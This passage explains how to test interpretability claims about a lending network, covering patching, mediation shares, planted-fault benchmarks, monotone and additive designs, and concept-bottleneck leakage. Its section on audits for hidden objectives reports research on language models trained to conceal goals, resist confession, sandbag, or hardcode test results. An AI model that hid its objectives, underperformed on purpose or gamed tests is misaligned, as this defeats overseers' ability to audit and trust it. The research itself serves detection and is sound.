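The network now classifies both class B cases as class A, which is the result a successful test would produce. But the first case is classified this way through neuron 3, which no natural case activates, so its result does not show how the network normally recognises class A. When the researchers moved the altered activations back into the region spanned by natural class A cases, neuron 3 was no longer active.

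Grant and colleagues consider some divergence harmless. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, where W is the next layer's weight matrix, then δ does not change what that layer computes. Whether other divergence matters depends on the claim. The claim that steering can change the score only requires the score to change, but a claim about how the network normally works requires the change to happen through a route the network normally uses.

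A validator should first take replacement values from the edited version of the same account and keep them within the range seen in real accounts. The validator should then measure how far the altered activations are from natural ones and list any neurons in later layers that become active only after the change. The test should also cover many kinds of account, because an abnormal state may affect the score for only some of them.

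Developers of search methods can also directly penalise divergence from natural activations. In an artificial task, this penalty reduced Grant's measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without making the interventions less successful. Across 30 runs, directions that caused more divergence generally worked less well on new classes. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence makes abnormal routes less likely but does not rule them out.

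### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

A related problem arises when researchers search for whichever direction makes patching succeed. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a direction can combine two unrelated parts, one that varies with the concept but does not affect the output, and a "dormant" one that affects the output but never varies in natural cases.

Suppose three neurons feed the score:

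log-odds = −3 + 0.7h₂ + 0.35h₃

Both h₁ and h₃ equal 1 for unstable incomes and 0 for stable ones, while h₂ is always 0. Making a customer's income unstable therefore adds 0.35 to the log-odds through h₃. The direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) does not include h₃. Patching the value along v from an unstable account into a stable one raises h₁ and h₂ by 0.5 each. The log-odds also rise by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, but through h₂, which is normally 0.

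The check is to patch h₁ and h₂ separately. Patching h₁ alone has no effect because the score does not depend on it, and patching h₂ alone has no effect because h₂ is zero in both accounts. Recording the natural range of h₂ would also show that the original patch moved it outside that range.

This danger mainly affects directions fitted to the output. A direction computed as the average difference between paired accounts has no dormant part, because a neuron that never varies has a difference of zero. A direction can also be sound even if some of its parts have little effect alone. When a network spreads a feature over hundreds of neurons, each neuron may contribute almost nothing, and part of the direction may harmlessly have no effect on the next layer. A direction is suspect if one of its parts moves the score but does not vary across real accounts.

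### Several accounts that pass the same test

Even when a patch uses natural values and works through a normal route, more than one description of the direction may fit the result. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues described small networks in which several different internal explanations passed the same tests. Sutter and colleagues made a more general argument the same year. According to Grant's summary, almost any proposed account can be matched to a network under certain assumptions, if the map between them is non-linear and flexible enough.

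Different accounts usually produce different activations, so a sufficiently flexible map can assign any label to each set of activations, including the correct answer. The map's success may then show what it can calculate rather than what the network represents.

One way to make false matches less likely is to allow only simple maps, such as a single direction, and test them on customers whose data was not used to fit them. Running the same search on a network with random weights shows how well a map can do without any learned features. But this limit to simple maps also rules out networks that represent a driver in a more complicated form.

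Even with a simple map, patching results can fit more than one interpretation of a direction. For the customer whose deposits alternate around an average of 3,000, income in the leanest month is 3,000 × (1 − CV). If every test pair follows this pattern, we can't tell whether the direction represents income stability or income in the leanest month, because both interpretations predict the same result for every patch. The three accounts built earlier for the stress tests can distinguish them, because they share a CV but differ in their leanest months. Patching the direction's value between these accounts should change the score if the direction represents income in the leanest month, but leave it nearly unchanged if the direction represents stability.

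A validator needs to rule out the alternative descriptions of the network that would make the documentation wrong, but does not need to show that only one description fits the whole network. If two descriptions give the same prediction for every account the bank could receive and every change the validator could make, choosing between them would not affect the bank's decisions.

### How much of the effect passes through the direction

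Patching can also estimate how much of a driver's effect passes through a direction. In the lending case, a standard fall in income stability adds 0.35 to the log-odds on average. The validator proceeds as follows:

1. Run the original account and record the direction's value, v·h.
2. Run the edited account, but set the direction back to the value from step 1 before the later layers continue.
3. Subtract the original account's log-odds from the result.
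4. Average over accounts that played no part in finding the direction.

With the direction held at its original value, the edit adds only 0.14. The share of the effect that passes through the direction is

1 − 0.14/0.35 = 60%

As a control, the validator holds the layer's activations fixed along random directions in which they vary about as much as they do along the stability direction. The edit then still adds 0.33 to the output, so the random directions account for only 6 percent of its effect. A direction fitted to scrambled stability labels is a stricter control.

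The share should come from the two averages, as here, not from averaging each customer's share. If an edit changes the output for one customer by 0.01, and by −0.02 when the direction is held fixed, that customer's share is 300 percent even though both effects are negligible.

The remaining 0.14 may pass through other features, such as the leanest month, but it could also reflect an error in the estimated direction. Suppose all of the effect passed through one true direction w and the score depended on nothing else in the layer. Holding an estimated direction v fixed would then remove a share equal to (v·w)², the squared cosine of the angle between them. An error of 39 degrees would produce a share of 60 percent. The validator can recalculate the direction on different samples of accounts to see how much it varies.

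The reverse test repeats the original run with the direction set to its value from the edited account. If the later layers were linear, this would add 0.21, the same amount that holding the direction fixed removed. A different figure means that the direction's effect depends on other activations. Both tests can be wrong in the same way. In the dormant example above, holding the false direction fixed would cancel the whole effect, so the checks on natural values apply here too.

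Next, the validator also holds a stability direction in a later layer. With both held, the edit adds 0.07, so together they account for 80 percent of the effect. The later direction's own share can be larger than the 20 percent it adds to the first direction's share. Suppose that holding it alone leaves 0.105, a share of 70 percent. The separate shares then add up to 130 percent because much of the effect passes through the first direction and then the second, so both shares include it.

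Compensation causes the opposite error. In the example with neurons a and b, holding either one at its value for a stable income leaves the full effect of 0.4, so each has a share of zero, even though holding both removes the entire effect. Routes can also partly cancel each other. If one adds 0.50 and another subtracts 0.15, the total effect is 0.35. Holding the first leaves −0.15, so its share is 143 percent, and holding the second leaves 0.50, so its share is −43 percent.

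The share also depends on the layer. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used the same kind of calculation on image classifiers that relied on irrelevant cues, such as the background behind a bird. They ran each image with and without the cue. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the run without the cue and measured how much of the cue's effect disappeared.

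In early layers, the replacement removed most of the effect. It typically stopped working 57 to 66 percent of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and model. The cue still influenced the prediction, but its information had spread to other locations. In 80 to 89 percent of cases, the spreading began before the replacement lost its effect. A low share in a late layer of the lending network could therefore mean that information about income stability has spread beyond the chosen direction, even if the score still depends on that information. Wang and Lu replaced locations in an image, not directions, so their depth figures can't be used to choose which layer of a lending network to test. The validator should measure the share at several layers and report each result with its layer and a list of everything else held fixed.

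## How well the tests perform on models whose drivers are known

In the lending case, the stability direction accounted for 60 percent of the driver's effect, compared with 6 percent for random directions. That result would be weak evidence if the same procedure also gave 60 percent on networks that ignore income stability. To learn how often a test gives the wrong answer, researchers have to run it on models whose drivers they already know.

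### What a pass is worth

A proper trial of a test needs both faulty and sound networks. One group trains some networks on data that contains a shortcut and others on data that does not. The group then edits inputs to confirm that each faulty network uses the shortcut, since networks trained on such data do not always learn to use it. A second group tests all the networks without knowing which are faulty or what the fault is. The detection rate is the share of faulty networks that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound networks that it flags.

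Suppose a test catches 70 percent of faults and flags 10 percent of sound models, and a bank uses it where 20 percent of models are faulty. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Sound | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Of the 780 models that pass, 60 are faulty, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 20 percent to about 8 percent. A flag raises it to 64 percent. If half of the bank's models were faulty, a pass would still leave a 25 percent chance. Judging how much a pass lowers the chance of a fault requires the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate, because a test that flagged 70 percent of both sound and faulty models would leave the original 20 percent chance unchanged.

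Small trials give only rough estimates of the detection rate. If testers catch 14 of 20 faulty models, the 95 percent interval for that rate runs from 46 to 88 percent. The chance that a model that passes is faulty could then be from 3 to 13 percent, even if the false-alarm rate were known exactly.

### Planted shortcuts

In an early trial of this kind, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added one of three signals (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85 percent of them into that class, and as sound if each of the three signals moved fewer than 10 percent.

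Attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, did highlight the tag in faulty models. But they also highlighted it in sound ones. The table gives the similarity between each method's map and a correct map for a faulty model, which would mark only the tag. A score of 1 means that the two are identical:

| Method | Hand X-rays: faulty model | Hand X-rays: sound model | Dogs: faulty model | Dogs: sound model |
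|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (derivatives averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, plain derivatives highlighted the tag slightly more for the model that didn't use it than for the model that did. Guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only positive signals as it moves back through the layers, was the best at finding the tag but also produced some of the most misleading maps for sound models.

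TCAV, the concept-vector method, produced fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for faulty and sound models were too similar to tell apart. A validator who tests only the documented drivers could therefore get normal results from a network that relies on something else.

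Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Only some participants knew about possible shortcuts. Among those who did not, the median rating for faulty models was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with no explanation. A rating of 3 is not a clear rejection, and the method that ranks training examples by influence also led to a median of 3 for sound models. Among participants who knew about the shortcuts, only those using TCAV rejected the faulty models, with a median of 2.

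Other researchers soon reached a more favourable view. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a way to compare all types of explanation on shortcuts unknown to the tester, and concluded that some types may be effective. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five shortcuts in sound recordings, and the models learned four of them. The method clearly identified three of these. For the fourth, which was wind, it reported a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on models that had not learned a shortcut. These results are encouraging, but three successes out of four are compatible with a true detection rate from 19 to 99 percent.

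### Audits for hidden objectives

Language models allow a harder test, because developers can train a model to conceal its fault. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to seek high ratings from the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques used in the audit, and inspecting active features helped teams identify the objective.

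The audit showed that people can find a concealed objective without knowing beforehand what it is. But all four teams examined the same model, so their three successes do not establish a 75 percent detection rate for faults in general. Testers did worse in a later game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where they looked for models that deliberately underperform. They classified one of five models correctly, then two of five once they could also train the models. Harmless quirks caused false alarms in several methods.

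People cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. Two of the four versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents describing it. The researchers used a stronger method to train one version in each pair not to confess, and a weaker method for the other.

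The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ran 16 times per model with each tool and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right:

| Extra tool | Needs access to internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
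| Fixing the first words of the reply, with many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with prompts left to the agent | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Tools that used only inputs and outputs did best, but mainly when another model generated varied prompts for them. The text-continuation tool was unusually well suited to models trained on documents, the format it reproduces, and reached 83 to 87 percent on them. The hardest group of models was trained on conversations, with the stronger method for preventing confession. On that group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

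Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained on documents with the weaker protection. On one such model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs without any internal access when it used generated prompts and set the first words of the model's reply. Across all types of model, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates a layer's activity directly into words, helped little.

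Useful evidence did not always lead the agent to the right answer. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

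These success rates are not directly comparable with the 70 percent in the example above. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate, and an agent allowed ten guesses can succeed even if nine are wrong. A validator who reported ten possible undocumented drivers for every network would need to test each one before calling it a finding.

### Hidden rules over named inputs

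In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to credit scoring. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of those fields. Some models learned to explain the true rule, some learned a false explanation based on other fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

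An AI agent saw ten randomly chosen cases with the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one extra method. It then had to state the rule, which another model applied to new cases. The table shows the percentage of the new decisions that this predicted correctly:

| Extra information | No explanation learned | True explanation learned | False explanation learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
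| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Derivatives for each field | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a program searches possible trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Stated reasons were the best source when true, but slightly harmful when false. Relevance patching, which refines derivatives by passing relevance scores back through the layers, gave the most reliable improvement. But a simple program with no access to the model's internals did about as well as plain derivatives by averaging over decision trees consistent with the ten cases, though it had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a tree.

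The internal methods differed more in how well they found the right fields than in how well they predicted decisions. Field-finding was scored by combining how many of the named fields were right with how many of the right fields were named. For models that had learned no explanation, this score rose from 61.6 without extra information to 78.4 with relevance patching, but only to 63.2 with autoencoder features. Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each method measured. Whether a field was part of the rule explained 56 percent of the variation in relevance-patching scores, beyond what the field's identity and value explained, but at most 2 percent for the autoencoder and logit-lens scores. Most of the methods that did poorly largely detected which field was present, whether or not the decision depended on it.

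Unlike a validator, the agents could not choose their cases. If a rule uses only one field, a validator can identify it by changing each of the ten fields in turn in a single case, provided each change is large enough to cross the threshold. *Pando* therefore gives little reason to prefer internal methods to a direct sensitivity test for named inputs.

### Benchmarks for internal mechanisms

These trials measure whether a tester finds the fault, but not whether a method has found the right part of the network, which matters for a claim about representation. To test that, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a set of 86 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with known mechanisms. For all but one, they started from a short program and assigned each of its steps to a component. During training, they repeatedly copied a component's activity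 from one input's run into another's. If the component had a step assigned to it, the output had to change as the program's output would, and if it had none, the output had to stay the same.

The second requirement was essential. In networks trained without it, the assigned components passed every test, but components outside the intended mechanism still affected the output. A validator who tests only the expected feature could likewise miss other features that affect the output.

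Gupta and colleagues then compared five methods for finding the mechanism in 16 of these networks, scoring each on how well it ranked true connections above false ones. ACDC, which tries removing connections and keeps those whose removal matters, scored best. A method that uses derivatives at several points to estimate the effect of patching each connection was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC and needed much less computation.

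These networks have limits as tests, even though their intended components are known. When Gupta and colleagues replaced a component's activity with its average, only the intended components mattered, but when they replaced it with zero, others did too. The training also made derivatives unusually small, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues considered the networks too simple for a meaningful test of sparse autoencoders because each network performs only one task.

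Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, mostly used ordinary language models instead. One part of the benchmark scores methods that select the connections needed for a task. If m is the model's preference for one answer over another, the share of that preference that a set of connections C preserves is

f = [m(C) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

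where "nothing" means that every component has been replaced. The benchmark measures f for sets of many sizes and averages its distance from 1, so 0 is a perfect score. On a task about who receives an object in a sentence, the derivative-based method scored 0.01 on Llama 3.1 8B, while randomly chosen connections scored 0.74. Replacement values from a matched input worked better than averages, which supports taking them from an edited version of the same account.

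The other part of *MIB* is closer to finding a documented driver. Researchers propose a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, and each method looks for it in a layer. The score is the percentage of cases in which patching that part of the layer changes the output as the proposal predicts. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, the results were:

| What the method patches | Position of the answer | Continent of a city | Carried digit in addition |
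|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable | 74 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 69 | 68 | 47 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 55 | 64 | 38 |
| The whole layer's activity at that point in the text | 47 | 53 | 35 |

Selected neurons beat autoencoder features in all three cases, consistent with the newer work on neurons described earlier. Trained directions did best, but they had the most help because the method searches for directions that make patching succeed, so the earlier warning about dormant pathways applies to them. The low scores for the carried digit are ambiguous because the model may add numbers without representing a carried digit. In an ordinary model, nobody knows the true mechanism, so a low score can mean either that the method is poor or that the proposed mechanism is wrong.

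Mueller and colleagues also trained one network to have a known mechanism, following the example of *InterpBench*. Ranking this network's connections at random gave an AUC of 0.44, and the best method reached 0.81. Patching each connection exactly gave only 0.28, perhaps because it takes so much computation that the researchers used fewer examples. Exact patching can also miss connections that matter only in combination.

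### Whether planted faults resemble ordinary ones

Researchers added the fault to most of the language models in these trials through brief extra training after the main training had finished. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much this matters. They used seven training methods to give small models three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to find the quirks with several methods that examine a model's internals.

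Success in finding a quirk depended heavily on how the model had acquired it. One method, which uses a second language model to answer questions about the first one's activations, identified the quirk 41 percent of the time in directly trained models but only 16 percent of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. It succeeded about 11 percent of the time when the researchers worked the quirk into the original training data for a late stage of training. This last way of introducing a quirk is probably the closest of the three to how an ordinary fault arises. Most of the strongest results also required a copy of the model without the quirk for comparison, which a validator seldom has.

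Adding a fault can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models on the same rules with a gentler method. The original versions had lost about 14 percent of their general chat quality. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality recovered most. This is only a correlation, but the lens's poor results in *Pando* may be partly due to damage to the models.

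Damage also does not always make a fault harder to find. Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in medical models, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent investigate 163 versions. For the racial bias, internal activity revealed more in models that had kept more medical knowledge. For a gender bias, it revealed less in models that had kept more chat quality. A bank therefore cannot correct a published detection rate by assuming that planted faults are always easier, or always harder, to find.

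Faults from ordinary training avoid this problem, but there is no complete list of them to check against. *UNMASK* looked for such faults in text classifiers by having a language model propose suspicious patterns, keeping those that correlated with a label, and editing them out to see whether the prediction changed. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it confirmed 9 of 10 candidate patterns on BERT and 6 on RoBERTa. These included two shortcuts that earlier researchers had documented, negation and words shared between the sentences. On a sentiment task, it confirmed none. Rediscovering known shortcuts is good evidence that the method works, but its overall detection rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many others it missed.

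A bank is better placed than most of these researchers because a small scoring network takes little compute to train from scratch. It can train faulty networks on data with a planted fault, for example by altering recorded defaults so that region adds 0.15 to the log-odds. It can then train sound networks on the same accounts with region made irrelevant, and check that both groups predict equally well on data without the planted pattern. Measuring a 70 percent detection rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 faulty networks. These should cover weak effects as well as strong ones, since a test that finds a regional effect of 0.5 may miss one of 0.1. The bank can also add older models in which it has found a real fault, as long as the testers don't know about the fault.

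## Building the drivers into the network

The tests described so far apply to a trained network. Developers can make a validator's work easier by restricting the network before they train it. Monotone networks fix the direction of a driver's effect, additive networks keep the effects of different inputs separate, and concept bottleneck models compute every prediction from a layer of named concepts.

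### Monotone networks

In a monotone network, the output can never fall when a chosen input rises. The simplest way to guarantee this is to use activation functions that never decrease and to keep the weights W non-negative in every layer:

z = σ(Wx + b), with every entry of W ≥ 0

If an input rises, each neuron's activation z rises or stays the same, and so does the score. A validator can therefore confirm the direction of an input's effect for every possible customer by inspecting the weights and activation functions.

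Checking the size of the effect still requires a sensitivity test. The small network used earlier is monotone in both utilisation and the debt ratio, but a small rise in utilisation has no effect for some borrowers.

Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, extends the guarantee to sequences, such as a borrower's monthly exposure x₁ to x_T. The network keeps a fading total e and a running maximum m:

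eₜ = α·eₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ), with α between 0 and 1

mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ))

score = F(e_T, m_T)

The functions g₁, g₂ and F are learned but can never decrease as their inputs rise, so raising any month's exposure cannot lower the score. The equations also show how quickly an effect should fade. If α is 0.9 and g₁(x) = x, an extra unit of exposure in the last month adds 1 to the final total, while one twelve months earlier adds about 0.28.

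Tan checked 128,724 pairs of sequences in which one sequence had equal or higher exposure in every month. The monotone network never gave that sequence a lower score. Unconstrained networks did in 38.5 to 40.4 percent of pairs, some of which Tan had searched for deliberately. Penalizing these errors during training reduced the rate only to about 35 percent, so a penalty is a poor substitute for building the constraint into the network.

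The constraint hardly reduced accuracy. Across five kinds of synthetic data, the monotone network's AUC differed from that of the better of two unconstrained sequence networks by between −0.0004 and +0.0023. However, risk never fell with exposure in these datasets, so the constraint was always correct. It could reduce accuracy much more if the documented direction were wrong for some customers.

Tan also argues that this comparison is the wrong one for many lenders. These lenders already feed summaries such as trailing averages into monotone decision trees, which gives them the same guarantee. Learning the summaries instead raised AUC by up to 0.019 when the hand-chosen ones discounted older data at the wrong rate, but by no more than 0.004 over the strongest hand-built alternative.

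Guaranteeing that the score is monotone in every raw input does not suit income stability. If a customer's deposits alternate between 2,850 and 3,150, raising a low deposit makes income more even and raising a high one makes it less even. A score that can only move one way when a deposit rises therefore cannot track stability. Tan excludes variance from the score for this reason. A bank can instead calculate the coefficient of variation (CV), add it as an input column and make estimated risk monotone in it.

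### Additive networks

An additive neural network has a separate small network for each input and, if needed, for selected pairs of inputs:

log-odds = β + Σ sᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ sⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

If utilisation is not paired with another input, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds s(0.6) − s(0.5) for every borrower, so a single curve gives the result of the sensitivity test for the whole portfolio. If utilisation is paired with the debt ratio, the validator needs a grid of values for the two inputs. The small network above would need this kind of pair because the effect of each input depends on the other. This form cannot represent an effect that depends on three inputs at once.

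Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, built an additive network for insurers and compared it with standard models. They used two synthetic datasets of 50,000 observations each and 163,212 Belgian motor policies. For inputs with a known direction, they replaced the small network with a grid of values that training could not put in the wrong order. The table gives each model's average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model had assigned higher probability to the actual outcomes:

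| Model | Synthetic claims, low noise | Synthetic claims, high noise | Belgian claim frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model | 2.64 | 5.17 | 0.3803 |
| Boosted decision trees | 1.72 | 4.57 | 0.3798 |
| Unconstrained neural network | 2.16 | 4.86 | 0.3795 |
| Additive neural network | 1.65 | 4.25 | 0.3788 |

The synthetic results favour the additive network because the researchers generated the claims from single and pairwise effects only. On the Belgian data, it beat the unconstrained network by about 0.2 percent on one split. This is good evidence that the restriction did no harm there, but it only weakly suggests that the restriction helped.

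The curves describe the additive network exactly, but they do not determine how to divide an effect among related inputs. When Laub and colleagues added terms for pairs of inputs, latitude, longitude, policyholder age and car age each became less important on their own. The network could still split an effect between two nearly identical columns in many ways, as in the earlier example of correlated inputs.

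### Concept bottlenecks

Monotone and additive networks are most useful when each driver has a column. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a design for images and other inputs that have no such columns:

ĉ = g(x)

output = f(ĉ)

The first part of the network, g, estimates named concepts from the input, and the second part, f, receives only those estimates. In one application, g estimated concepts such as bone spurs from an X-ray, and f used those estimates to predict the severity of arthritis. These models were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

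In the lending case, g could estimate the three documented drivers from the transaction history, and f could be

log-odds = −4 + 1.75·CV + 4·debt burden + 0.4·missed payments.

The validator can now change a driver without editing transactions. Raising the CV estimate from 0.05 to 0.25 adds 0.35 for every customer, which is within the documented range. But this tests only f, so the validator must still edit transaction histories to check that g's estimate follows the actual CV and nothing else.

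Suppose g adds 0.086 to the CV estimate of every customer in one region. Region then adds 1.75 × 0.086, or about 0.15, to the log-odds, which is three times the tolerance. If the developers check only whether g puts customers on the correct side of the 0.15 cutoff, they may miss this. Stable customers in that region get 0.136 instead of 0.05, and unstable ones get 0.336 instead of 0.25, so g still classifies all of them correctly. Researchers call this leakage because the concept estimate carries information that the concept does not contain.

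### Early evidence of leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong signs of leakage in the arthritis task. They compared three ways of training the model. Joint training adjusts f and g together. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's estimates, while independent training fits f to the true concept values. They also gave f the true values at test time, to measure how much the concepts themselves could predict. The table shows the typical error in predicted severity:

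| Model | One concept at a time | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, the network's estimate of a single concept predicted severity almost as well as all ten. Predicting severity from one estimated concept gave an error of 0.44, compared with 0.80 from that concept's true value, so the estimate must have carried other information about severity. Margeloiu and colleagues note that the result depends on how much weight training gives to concept accuracy. They thought independent training might be the only one of the three methods to work as intended.

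Margeloiu and colleagues also found that networks seemed to predict concepts from the wrong part of an image. In bird photographs, attribution maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and maps for "leg colour" missed the legs. Such maps are weak evidence, as the earlier trials with planted shortcuts showed, and Margeloiu and colleagues doubted that they suited this task. But the dataset made the mistake easy, because every bird of a species had the same concept labels. A network could therefore recognise the species from the bird's head and predict the wing pattern without using the wing.

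### Newer measurements

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of bottleneck model on bird images edited to replace one attribute with another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34 percent of cases, which was below chance. Yet all but one had a concept accuracy of 95 or 96 percent on ordinary photographs.

To measure leakage, they calculated how much more an estimate ĉ reveals about the outcome y than the true concept c does:

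leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and I is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. Models that passed only yes-or-no concept values to f had almost no leakage, while those that passed continuous values leaked more. However, blocking leakage sometimes made the predictions much worse:

| Images | Yes-or-no values: accuracy | Continuous values: accuracy | Ordinary network: accuracy |
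|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Objects with labelled parts (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Objects with labelled parts (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a model given the true concept values reached 12 percent accuracy. The models with continuous values must therefore have got most of their accuracy from information other than whether the named parts were present.

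A leakage score of zero does not show that a network follows its documented drivers. An inaccurate concept estimate can lose information about the concept and gain information about region, and the two changes can cancel in the formula. A network can also score low by predicting the label from the image instead of from its concepts. One design in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) did this and scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck.

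*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a more direct check, which keeps only concepts that should be irrelevant to the outcome. If f still predicts the outcome well from the estimates of these concepts, the estimates are leaking.

### Proposed repairs

Several methods penalize a model during training for using information beyond the named concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed one that limits each estimate to what its concept requires. In the tests by Alshami's team, this model had the highest accuracy on birds, 74 percent, but its concept accuracy was only 72 percent. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a similar penalty reduced leakage even after the researchers removed many of the concepts.

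Better use of yes-or-no values may recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) modelled which concepts tend to occur together and raised accuracy on birds from 67.3 percent for the standard yes-or-no version to 72.4 percent. But correcting one concept in this model also updates the others, so a validator testing a single driver must hold the others fixed.

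A simpler repair in the lending case is to replace the learned g with a short program that calculates the CV, debt burden and missed payments exactly. If f receives only these values, changing the shop names cannot affect the score unless it changes the values. The bank needs learned concept estimates only for drivers it cannot calculate, such as the tone of a loan officer's note.

### Training for causal concept effects

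Developers can also train a network directly to pass tests of its concepts' effects. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) did this with a design called CCW-Net in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. CCW-Net converts the internal activity of an existing network into one vector Mⱼ for each concept. The vector's length represents whether the concept is present, and its direction represents how the concept appears in that case. A final part, f, computes the output from the vectors.

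Let Aⱼ be the change in output when concept j alone is switched on, starting from all-zero vectors. Let Bⱼ be the change when an active version of j replaces an absent one and everything else stays the same. If y is the correct output, the main losses, averaged over the training cases, are:

- necessity: Σ Bⱼ², over the absent concepts
- sufficiency: [f(0) + Σ Aⱼ − y]², with the sum over the present concepts
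- independence: [f(M) − f(0) − Σ Aⱼ]², with the sum over all concepts

A fourth loss prevents a few of the concepts that are present from producing the whole effect. Each of the four losses has a weight of 0.1, and training adds them to the usual losses for the output and the concept labels.

The researchers then measured what share of the output's changes passed through concepts that were present. Absent concepts should contribute almost nothing. The table gives the average share over ten training runs, with 95 percent intervals:

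| Task | CCW-Net with the four losses | CCW-Net without them | Earlier concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another aircraft | 94.5% ± 2.2 | 88.1% ± 4.3 | 50.0% ± 6.2 |
| Driving a simulated car | 89.8% ± 2.5 | 87.5% ± 4.9 | 33.1% ± 1.6 |
| Identifying birds | not tested | 91.3% ± 0.3 | 41.6% ± 0.6 |

All the models predicted their concepts with at least 90 percent accuracy on average, so concept accuracy did not reveal the difference. Most of the improvement came from the design, in which a zero vector adds nothing to the output, rather than from the new losses. The car version was less accurate at predicting the original driver's actions, with an error of 0.0419 compared with 0.0015 for the earlier model, although both could complete the task.

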